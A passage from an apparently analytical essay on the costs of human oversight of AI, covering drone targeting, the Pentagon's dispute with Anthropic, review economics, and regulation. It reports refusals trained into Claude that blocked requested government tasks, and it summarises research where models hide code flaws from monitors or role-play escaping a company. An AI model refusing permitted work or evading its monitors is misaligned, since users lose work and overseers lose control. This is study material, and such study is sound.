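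Newer evidence supports the higher hit rates. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports a September 2026 trial in which seven companies' drones had to hit a moving armoured vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Six passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts. If every drone had a 75% chance per attempt, six or more companies would pass about 70% of the time. At 50%, that would happen only 6% of the time, and at 15% practically never. But the ministry doesn't mention jamming, and it didn't have pilots fly the same course by hand. It also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

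The technology has spread quickly. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the total. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The newsletter Trench Art, responding to Jajcay, argues that guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem he described.

### Who chooses the target?

A person who picks out a truck and lets software steer the last 500 metres has still decided to attack that truck. Human judgement over force disappears only when the software searches an area and chooses what to hit, because then nobody has judged that particular target. The figures above all concern software that steers to a target a person chose, so they don't measure what an army loses by insisting that people choose.

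*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports the Ukrainian government's position that a human must decide on any strike. It also quotes a pilot who could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in 2025 that both sides were using limited functions, such as terminal guidance, on the way to drones that rely fully on AI.

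The boundary is less clear at longer range. The same pilot says that if he marks a spot two or three kilometres from a car, the system adjusts its aim to the car. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it then searches for the target without contact. He expects operators to stay necessary even in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. A commander who refuses such searches gives up any target that moves after the link fails, and nobody has published how many targets are lost this way.

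Air combat provides clearer evidence about speed, though not about the choice to attack. In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held simulated dogfights in which a program made by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program always knew exactly where its opponent was, and it took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid in training. In September 2023, an AI flew a real, modified F-16 against a crewed one, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over. DARPA didn't disclose who won. A human could still authorise the fight and leave the flying to the machine, much as the drone pilot does.

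### Friendly fire and false alarms

Fast machines also make mistakes faster than people can correct them. In 1991, a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* locked on to a cloud of decoy metal strips released by the battleship USS *Missouri*, and several rounds hit the battleship, though nobody was hurt. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The computer had misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification. In the case of the F/A-18, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to readiness without realising that in automatic mode this would make them fire.

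The US Defense Science Board reported that the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles in that war, so two of their eleven targets were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each of those missiles. When friendly aircraft outnumber threats by that much, even a very low error rate produces many wrong targets. Commanders could have required a slower check, at the risk of letting a missile through. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how many people were where the missile would have landed.

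Hurried human approval doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* decided to shoot down what turned out to be an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Extra time is most valuable where a mistake could start a war. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. An automatic counterattack would have been faster but catastrophic. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND researchers describe a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

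Governments can also give themselves more time. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether an apparent attack is real and still retaliate. The submarines are expensive, but a country that has them loses little by letting people deliberate. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

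### The Pentagon's rules and its quarrel with Anthropic

For other weapons, the US defence department relies on Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that only finishes an attack on a target its pilot has chosen doesn't count. The directive permits autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but it does require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from review, so the directive is most permissive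 where delay would be most dangerous.

Anthropic wanted a firmer limit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

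The dispute threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and business from other military contractors, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives said the damage could reach billions of dollars. The contract is about 0.3% of the company's annualized revenue in July, and a loss of $5 billion a year would be less than 8%. On those figures, the department imposed a serious but survivable level cost, though a supplier that sells mainly to armed forces might not have survived it.

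The courts disagree about whether the department could do this. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

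The department's argument was partly about performance. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that the court's majority thought it reasonable to fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after the designation, which suggests that it still found the restricted model useful.

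Anthropic's reason for the limit was that today's AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If that is right, an army loses little by accepting the limit and may avoid some friendly fire. Neither side published figures that would settle the question. But the dispute shows that a buyer can punish a supplier for setting a limit before any battle has tested whether the limit matters. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that contractors would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation, so other suppliers may accept those demands without contesting them.

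### Does the faster side win the war?

A side can lose many engagements and keep fighting. Ukraine was a world leader in drones in 2025 and was still slowly losing ground, as Justin Bronk points out in *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, written for RUSI, a London defence institute. He credits drones with helping to prevent large Russian breakthroughs. But Russia had more troops and formidable defences against drones, and its forces were hunting down the drone pilots. Bronk regards artillery, air power and anti-tank missiles as faster or more reliable than drones for many purposes. Baker's *Drones haven't won the fight in Ukraine* similarly describes heavy drone use as a way to make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

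This is weak evidence about a one-sided penalty, because both armies use drones with terminal guidance. If one side's drones hit 43% of the time and the other's 62%, and the sides' overall strength differed by the same ratio, the contest formula would give the weaker side a 41% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and 14% at 5. Troops, artillery and allies would make the real gap in strength smaller.

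The weaker side can also copy its opponent. According to CSIS, adversaries can reproduce drone hardware within weeks, although encrypted software takes longer. If an army that had declined to use a $100 module survived its first defeats, it could start buying the module. Competition would then have forced the army to drop its restriction, as it forced the exchange to drop its slow trading floor.

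Many military decisions, such as whether to open an offensive, which city to defend or when to negotiate, take days or months, so requiring a human to make them adds little delay. Human control over those choices becomes a serious disadvantage only if an enemy's AI can plan and carry out a whole campaign before the other side's generals have met.

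## Does the penalty grow or shrink as AI becomes more capable?

A fixed human delay becomes a greater disadvantage as the work around it speeds up, in an office as much as in a war. But a more capable AI also makes fewer mistakes, can do some of the checking, and may be easier or harder to align, so the three costs that make up the oversight penalty need not move together. (Calculations that name no source are own arithmetic.)

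### A fixed review in a faster job

Suppose a job takes a person *w* hours, an AI does it *k* times as fast, and a reviewer then spends *h* hours on the result. The job takes *w*/*k* hours without review and *w*/*k* + *h* hours with it. Dividing the second by the first gives

time with review / time without review = 1 + *h* × *k* / *w*

For a job that takes a person eight hours and a reviewer 24 minutes, the formula gives these results:

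| Speed of the AI | Time without review | Time with review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 8 hours | 8 hours 24 minutes | 1.05 |
| 10 times a person | 48 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1.5 |
| 100 times a person | 5 minutes | 29 minutes | 6 |

The review adds 24 minutes in every row, so the job with oversight always takes at least that long, however fast the AI becomes. Nearly all the benefit of further speed therefore goes to the rival that skips the review.

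If the AI can start the next job while the reviewer reads, the firm can hire more reviewers and spend more on wages instead of losing time. The term *h* × *k* / *w* is also the number of reviewers needed to keep up with one AI that works without a break. One reviewer can serve 20 AIs that work at human speed, but an AI that works 100 times as fast needs five reviewers to itself. Extra reviewers don't help if each step depends on an approved result from the last one, as in a research project or a military campaign. The overseen side then completes one step for every six its rival completes.

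Firms can't always find more reviewers quickly. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models an occupation in which machines do part of the checking and a fixed number of people do the rest. In its example, machines handle 20% of the checking and people have time for half of what remains, so 60% of the work gets checked. If AI produced ten times as much work and nobody hired more people, the share checked would fall to 24%.

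Better accuracy may not make up for a larger volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The error rate would have to fall by two-thirds to keep their number constant.

### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this imbalance. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They rank tasks from the easiest to automate, at 0, to the hardest, at 1, and give each task two costs:

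cost to automate = task's rank / effective computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Effective computing power includes the knowledge AI can draw on. Feedback time is how long the true outcome takes to appear, which is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a new company. The formula counts the whole wait, not just the minutes spent reading, because someone remains responsible for an undetected mistake until it is discovered. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

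Firms automate a task once the AI costs less than a person, but they can check the work only if verification fits their budget. Suppose the wage is $100 an hour, the budget is $1,000 a task, and experience is set at 1. Firms can then check any task whose outcome appears within ten hours. If computing power grows tenfold, they can automate up to ten times as many tasks, but the ten-hour limit doesn't change. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone".

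They expect the limit to tighten. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so as AI takes over that work, there will be fewer experienced people to check its output. If experience fell by half in the example, firms could check only tasks that give feedback within five hours. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data. A firm that uses unchecked AI keeps the savings and passes some of the risk on to others. As its own share of the damage approaches zero, its most profitable budget for checking shrinks towards the minimum. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that calls to use AI only to assist people will survive competitive pressure, and he recommends investing in tools that monitor AI's output.

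The theory describes how the penalty could grow but doesn't measure it. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they only sketch several extensions, including the one about firms' incentives. Their most important assumption is that the cost to verify doesn't depend directly on computing power. Better AI can lower that cost only if somebody uses it to shorten the feedback time or make experts more effective. Catalini and colleagues therefore partly assume the widening gap between doing and checking rather than prove it.

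The effect of experience is also uncertain. In one extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. If pay rose with experience to the power 1.5, a reviewer with twice the experience would cost 41% more per check, even though the check took half as long. Training more experts would then help only if it also lowered their pay.

In this theory too, people have to keep working to maintain alignment. Alignment settles at *T* / (*T* + *η* × gap), where *T* is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, the gap is the share of tasks that AI can do minus the share that people can check, and *η* (eta) is how quickly unchecked AI drifts from what people want. With a gap of 11 percentage points, keeping alignment at 90% would take nearly all the time that people have if *η* is 1, but only about a tenth of it if *η* is 0.1. Nobody has measured *η*, so the theory allows for either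 a very large penalty or a modest one.

No one seems to have published a detailed reply to Catalini and colleagues' argument yet. They themselves describe many tasks to which the worry doesn't apply, because checking an answer is far easier than finding it. A mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how the AI discovered it. Overseeing that kind of work could remain easy however capable the AI becomes.

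### Fewer mistakes and less attentive reviewers

When an AI makes fewer mistakes, reviewers have less to correct but also save the firm less. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats the cost of a delegated job as the sum of the costs of running the AI, checking its work, and redoing the job whenever the check finds an error. Suppose a check costs $40 and catches 90% of errors, redoing the job costs $400, and an uncaught error does $1,000 of damage.

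If the AI gets 80% of jobs right, checking and redoing work costs an average of $112 a job and prevents $180 of damage, so the overseen firm is $68 a job better off than its rival. At 99% accuracy, the cost falls to about $44, but the damage prevented falls to $9, so the overseen firm is about $35 a job worse off. The penalty goes from negative to positive even though oversight costs less.

The penalty would become negative again if an uncaught error did more than about $4,800 of damage. That could well happen, because firms tend to give a more reliable AI more important work. So as AI becomes more reliable, oversight saves less money on any given kind of job, but it may save more as firms give the AI bigger jobs.

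Reviewers may also stop checking AI output properly as AI becomes more reliable. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI rarely fails, its reviewer has little reason to read carefully, so keeping the reviewer alert requires much higher pay.

The arithmetic is simple if the firm pays a bonus whenever the final output is correct. Suppose careful reading costs the reviewer $5 worth of effort and catches 90% of errors, while skimming catches none. Careful reading is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

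bonus × error rate × 0.9 ≥ $5

The bonus has to be at least $56 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $556 at 1%, and $5,556 at 0.1%. The firm also pays it on nearly every job, since the output is nearly always correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* quotes Cachon as saying that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

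A firm could avoid this by secretly planting an error in one document out of 20 and paying $111 for each planted error found. Careful reading would again be worthwhile, and the average cost would be $5 a document however reliable the AI becomes. The method works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, which is hard to arrange for mistakes that nobody has seen before.

Even a well-paid reviewer may miss a larger share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers often misjudge how good the AI is and put their effort in the wrong place, so a better AI doesn't necessarily improve the team.

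Proving that a system is reliable also takes more checks when errors are rare. About 300 checks without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. *The Verification Tax* (2026) claims that 14,000 labelled examples can't meaningfully verify a model with more than about ten million parameters, which includes every leading model. That figure is unreliable because it depends on an assumed link between a model's size and its error rate, and with the values stated, the paper's own formula gives a limit of 14,000 parameters instead of ten million. More checks are needed only if people demand a lower error rate, for instance because the AI is doing far more work.

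### How fast must review improve?

So far the review has taken 24 minutes whatever the AI's speed. Reviewers will probably have better tools by the time an AI works 100 times as fast as a person. If review time falls in proportion to *k* raised to a power *a*, the ratio becomes

1 + (*h* / *w*) × *k*^(1 − *a*)

The ratio grows with the AI's speed if *a* is below 1, stays the same if *a* is exactly 1, and shrinks if *a* is above 1. For the same eight-hour job, with an AI 100 times as fast as a person:

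| Value of *a* | Time for review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 minutes | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 1.5 |
| 1 | 14 seconds | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 seconds | 1.005 |

A tenfold improvement in review therefore can't keep up with a hundredfold improvement in the AI, though it greatly reduces the ratio. To keep the ratio constant, a person would have to judge a day's work in 14 seconds. The experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code showed that hurried approvals can provide little protection, so at that speed software would have to do almost all of the checking.

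Firms can also ask for approval less often. If the AI does a job that would take a person 80 hours, and a reviewer still spends 24 minutes on the result, the ratio at a hundredfold speed is 1.5 instead of 6. But the reviewer then has the same 24 minutes to judge ten days of a person's work instead of one.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) shows how a review can become less informative as reports get longer. Suppose half of all AI-written reports are sound, the other half contain five false claims each, and a reviewer checks ten claims at random. If every report has 50 claims, a bad one passes 31% of the time, and a report that passes has a 76% chance of being sound. If every report has 500 claims, a bad one passes 90% of the time, and passing raises the chance that a report is sound only from 50% to 53%. The reviewer would have to check about 100 claims to catch bad reports as often as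 before. The longer bad reports do have a lower rate of false claims, which is good enough for some purposes, but not when a single false claim could make a bridge collapse.

Whether longer jobs need less oversight depends on the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes tasks by how many new decisions they involve and by how easily a machine can check the result. For routine work with automatic tests, human effort stays roughly constant however large the task is. The rewrite of Bun, in which one engineer supervised up to 64 agents, was close to this kind of work. For routine work without such tests, and for novel work with or without them, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Automatic tests reduce the effort that novel work of a given size takes but can't eliminate it, because people still have to decide what they want.

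If people have to contribute 5% of the hours that a job would once have taken, the job takes 1 + 0.05 × *k* times as long with oversight as without it, where *k* is how many times faster the AI works than people. At a hundredfold speed, that is six times as long, whether the job was once a day's work or a year's. Combining approvals therefore doesn't help much with product strategy or frontier research, where there are many new decisions and few reliable tests. The share of the work left to people might still fall if the AI learned its owners' wishes well enough to make more of the decisions as they would.

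### Can AI check AI?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automating the research could widen the gap by increasing the need, or narrow it by giving people better monitoring tools. But companies might not use those tools, because oversight still takes money and time.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system widens, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore propose using AI to help people judge a system's behaviour during training, and monitoring the system afterwards in case the training has failed to align it. They expect monitoring to improve as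 AI does. They leave harms that arise from competition among many actors out of the paper's scope, because preventing those often requires new norms or institutions. Their approach could reduce the burden of checking, but it doesn't address a rival that skips it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure whether a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. Language models played four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and a second model inspects the code. In another, models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The other two are the party game Mafia, in which a secret killer tries to avoid detection, and a role-play about an AI trying to break out of a company.

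They rated each model on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in 11. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed in a chain where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was about 50% in the debate and below 15% in the other three games, and it fell further for stronger systems. Adding more links doesn't easily solve this, because oversight has to succeed at every link. If five links each independently succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

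The trend differed from game to game. More capable judges did better in most versions of the debate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the role-play, too, only the overseers improved with general ability. In the hidden-flaw game, the attackers gained more than the inspectors, but only because they wrote more flaws that worked. Stronger models hid working flaws no better than weaker ones did. The results therefore don't support a general rule about whether oversight keeps pace with capability. They also come from simplified games and from models that newer ones have overtaken. Engels and colleagues note that many of the flaws would have been obvious to a person, and that role-playing an escape is different from actually escaping.

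AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the AI they check. Suppose an AI gets 1% of jobs wrong and an AI reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, one faulty job in 1,000 gets through. If the reviewer always misses half of the errors because both systems learned the same mistaken belief, and misses a tenth of the rest, 5.5 in 1,000 get through. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, since the measured cost of checking falls while the actual protection gets worse. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the related argument that if a person has to answer for the result, somebody must check the AI reviewer's work as well, and the final check falls to a human with limited time.

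Extra research on oversight might not close the gap either. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it easier to oversee. In one example, society shifts a growing share of its research effort to oversight, just fast enough to prevent capability from exploding. Capability still grows exponentially, and the ability to oversee it grows only half as fast. The example assumes that oversight research gets harder more quickly than capability research and benefits less from extra labour, which nobody has established. The paper also calls its use of the ratio of oversight to capability as a measure of adequate oversight "a modelling assumption".

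Companies have already handed much of the checking to software, as with code review and Claude Code's permission requests. The cost of oversight per job can clearly fall, but it is much less certain how much human control remains when it does.

### A tax that rises and then falls

As AI becomes more capable, the alignment tax might change differently from the cost of review. Experiments with existing models have given conflicting results on whether alignment reduces performance less in larger ones. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how much people must have invested in safety, at each level of investment in capability, to keep a dangerous technology safe. He defines the safety tax as the ratio of safety investment to capability investment, which makes it possible to consider how the tax changes over the whole course of development.

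Some safety problems need solving only once, as when builders learn to use fire-resistant materials and can then put up much larger buildings. Others keep returning, as in computer security, where each advance creates new ways to attack. Most technologies have both kinds of problem, so the penalty typically starts low, rises while people are working out how to make the technology safe, and then settles at the level needed to apply what they have learned.

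According to Cotton-Barratt, four features of the tax determine how hard it is for competitors to agree to pay it. He guesses that the most important is how high it peaks, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the tax's final level. If the tax never exceeds 0.1% of spending on capability, paying it should be relatively easy. If it reaches 1,000 times that spending, developers will need "some very serious coordination". These taxes would take 0.1% and 99.9% of the combined budget for safety and capability.

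*AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) argues that the safety tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. It predicts that the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe will be low before then, because systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent power base or secretly run a leading laboratory. It also predicts that by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of aligning and supervising it. A mature design might make the system's thinking safe by construction, so that it needs little oversight.

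The automation of research is also likely to be most uneven in the middle period. The necessary tax rises if AI speeds up capability research before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is more likely to speed up first, because its progress is easier to measure and safety work may need a kind of philosophical judgement. He says he isn't very confident in the overall picture.

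Will Aldred objected in the comments that AI might not develop this judgement when expected. He gave a superintelligence a 30% or 40% chance of being philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. He pointed out that OpenAI's o1 had improved much more on questions with clear answers than on those without, and philosophy has few clear answers.

Cotton-Barratt replied that designing safer AI needs only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test. He thinks developers could train AI to do this on problems whose answers they already know. He remains worried about harder questions, such as what is ultimately good. Aldred then questioned whether even the weaker skill would help make an AI want what its owners want. If it wouldn't, the tax could stay near its peak instead of falling.

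Cotton-Barratt measures how much safety spending is required, not the competitive loss it causes. A high tax puts nobody at a disadvantage if every developer pays it. If a developer pays and its rivals don't, it falls behind by an amount that depends on both the height and the length of the peak. Suppose a careful developer has to spend as much on safety as on capability for two years, while a rival with the same budget spends everything on capability. If progress is proportional to spending, the careful developer ends up a year behind and stays there, which is a level cost. A permanent tax of 1% would be a growth cost, but it would put the developer only about ten weeks behind after 20 years. The peak is therefore more dangerous if the outcome is decided while it lasts, and the tax's final level matters more if the contest goes on for centuries.

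### A share of the cost or a share of the value?

A sixfold difference in time or cost sounds ruinous, but it can be small compared with what the work is worth. Suppose an AI does a job worth $1,000 to the customer, and review costs $40. As the computing for each job gets cheaper, the review makes up a growing share of the cost. The table shows what happens to the overseen firm if competition drives each firm's price down to its costs, and what happens if the price stays at $500:

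| Computing per job | Cost with review, compared with no review | Sales lost if prices follow costs, elasticity of 5 | Profit per job lost if the price stays at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 1.1 times | 38% | 40% |
| $40 | 2 times | 97% | 9% |
| $4 | 11 times | Over 99.9% | 8% |

The same fall in computing costs makes a serious oversight penalty fatal for a firm that competes on price, but mild for one that can keep its prices up. Firms whose services look alike are closer to competing on price.

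Most firms, though, will use AI in their own work rather than sell it. For them, the job is still worth $1,000, and review reduces their net gain from $996 to $956, or by 4%. When computing cost $400, review reduced their gain by nearly 7%. If AI later does work worth $10,000 with the same review, the loss falls to about 0.4%.

Cheap AI also makes many small jobs worth doing for the first time. A firm without oversight can do a $20 job for $4 of computing and keep $16, but a firm that spends $40 reviewing each job has to turn it down. The overseen firm can avoid losing this work by reviewing only a sample of the small jobs, if a mistake in one of them does little harm. Competition may reduce the value of the $1,000 job once everybody can have it done for $4, which would bring the user's position closer to the seller's.

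The likely direction therefore differs for each part of the penalty:

| Component | What could raise it | What could lower it | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment tax | AI speeds up capability research before safety research, or behaves in ways that people can't judge | Better training methods, and AI that helps with safety research | Uncertain, with a possible rise before a fall |
| Human-oversight cost, relative to the cost of the AI's work | Cheaper and faster AI, scarce experts, inattentive reviewers | Automated checks, and fewer approvals for long routine jobs | Up, unless review improves as fast as the AI |
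| Human-oversight cost, relative to the value of the work | Rising pay for experts, or falling prices for the work | More valuable work for each hour of review | Flat or down where the work keeps its value |
| Autonomy premium | Rivals whose AI takes each new step without waiting | People approve rules or whole classes of action in advance | Up where each step depends on the last, small elsewhere |
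| Savings from caught errors, which reduce the penalty | More important work, where mistakes do more damage | Fewer errors, and errors that reviewers miss | Down for the same kind of job, possibly up as the stakes rise |

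## Can rules and customers cancel the penalty?

The overseen translation firm, which earned $2,660 a day less than its rival, could keep up if somebody else made up the difference. Its customers could pay $2.66 more for each of its 1,000 documents, a price rise of 27%. Courts could make the rival pay for its bad translations, or a government could fine it or shut it down. Whichever remedy people choose has to be about as large as the gap, which may widen as AI gets faster. (Calculations that name no source are own arithmetic.)

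### How quickly must a regulator stop offenders?

Suppose a country bans unoverseen firms, and its regulator finds and closes them at a yearly rate *d*. If they would otherwise outgrow overseen firms at a rate *s*, the growth gap falls to *s* − *d*, and the earlier formula becomes

odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^((*s* − *d*) × *t*)

Unoverseen firms therefore spread only if *s* is greater than *d*. A firm that faces a constant risk *d* of closure lasts 1/*d* years on average, so the regulator has to stop offenders within an average of 1/*s* years:

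| Growth gap (*s*) | Average time in which the regulator must stop an offender | Chance of stopping it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 100 years | 1% |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% a year | 2 years | 39% |
| 200% a year | 6 months | 86% |

Enforcement that is slightly too weak to cancel the penalty still slows the growth of unoverseen firms. If *s* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, they need 46 years to go from 1% of the market to half, compared with nine years without enforcement.

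Regulators usually order an offender to comply rather than shut it down, so the offender keeps the size it gained by breaking the rule. The threshold is the same, but above it the share without oversight settles at 1 − *d*/*s* instead of approaching 100%. With the same two values, that share settles at 20%.

The condition also assumes that no overseen firm drops oversight. If 1% of overseen firms do so each year because they fear losing, and the regulator closes offenders at a rate of 0.6 when the growth gap is 0.5, unoverseen firms still hold about 10% of the market.

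A regulator with a fixed staff can stop a smaller share of offenders as their number grows. If it can stop 50 firms a year, *d* is 0.5 when there are 100 offenders but only 0.05 when there are 1,000. With a growth gap of 50% a year, it can contain at most 100 equal-sized offenders. Enforcement that starts late may therefore fail even if the same effort would have worked earlier.

### How large must a fine be?

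A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if

yearly gain from dropping oversight < fine × yearly chance of detection

With a fine of 3% of turnover and a 20% chance of detection, breaking the rule pays whenever it gains the firm more than 0.6% of turnover. In the translation example, the most profitable firm takes in $12,000 a day. Using an aligned model would cost it $72 a day, exactly 0.6% of turnover, so the fine would be just large enough to persuade it. Reviewing every document would cost it $2,600 a day, or 22% of turnover, and a 3% fine wouldn't deter it from skipping the review even if the regulator caught it every year. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed a year's turnover.

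Losing permission to operate can be a much stronger deterrent. If a firm with a 20% profit margin is worth ten years' profit, closing it costs its owners twice its yearly turnover. A 20% chance of closure would therefore deter violations that gain the firm up to 40% of its yearly turnover.

Cruise, the robotaxi company, experienced both kinds of punishment. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about six metres, and the company left the dragging out of its initial account to regulators. Federal and state authorities fined it about $2 million, whereas its owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on the business. California also suspended Cruise's permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. When General Motors gave up on the robotaxis in December 2024, it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

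### Which rules require human oversight?

The EU's AI Act has the broadest requirement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override them and stop them safely. People must also stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much. Two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it only if the system does remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and governments can waive that rule for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision made by other systems. A firm could comply by having one trained employee watch a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, if that level of oversight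 suits the risk.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. It attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to the Commission's campaign to make Europe more competitive. Firms must also now "support" their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Several countries have yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise these systems, so *d* looks unlikely to be high on the first day.

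The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, a guide to the Act. The maximum rises to 7% or €35 million for banned uses of AI. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the €15 million limit is 15% of turnover. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever limit is lower, which weakens the deterrent for a small company that runs almost entirely on AI.

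American states have mostly required disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers must explain how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight, but the law doesn't require humans to approve what the model does. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. An Illinois law that took effect at the same time forbids employers from using AI that discriminates and requires them to tell workers when AI influences decisions about them, but it doesn't require a person to make those decisions.

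California's privacy regulations make human review relatively cheaper without requiring it. From January 2027, businesses that let software make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire or lend to them, must explain how the software works and in many cases let people opt out. These duties don't apply if a person who understands the software's output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision.

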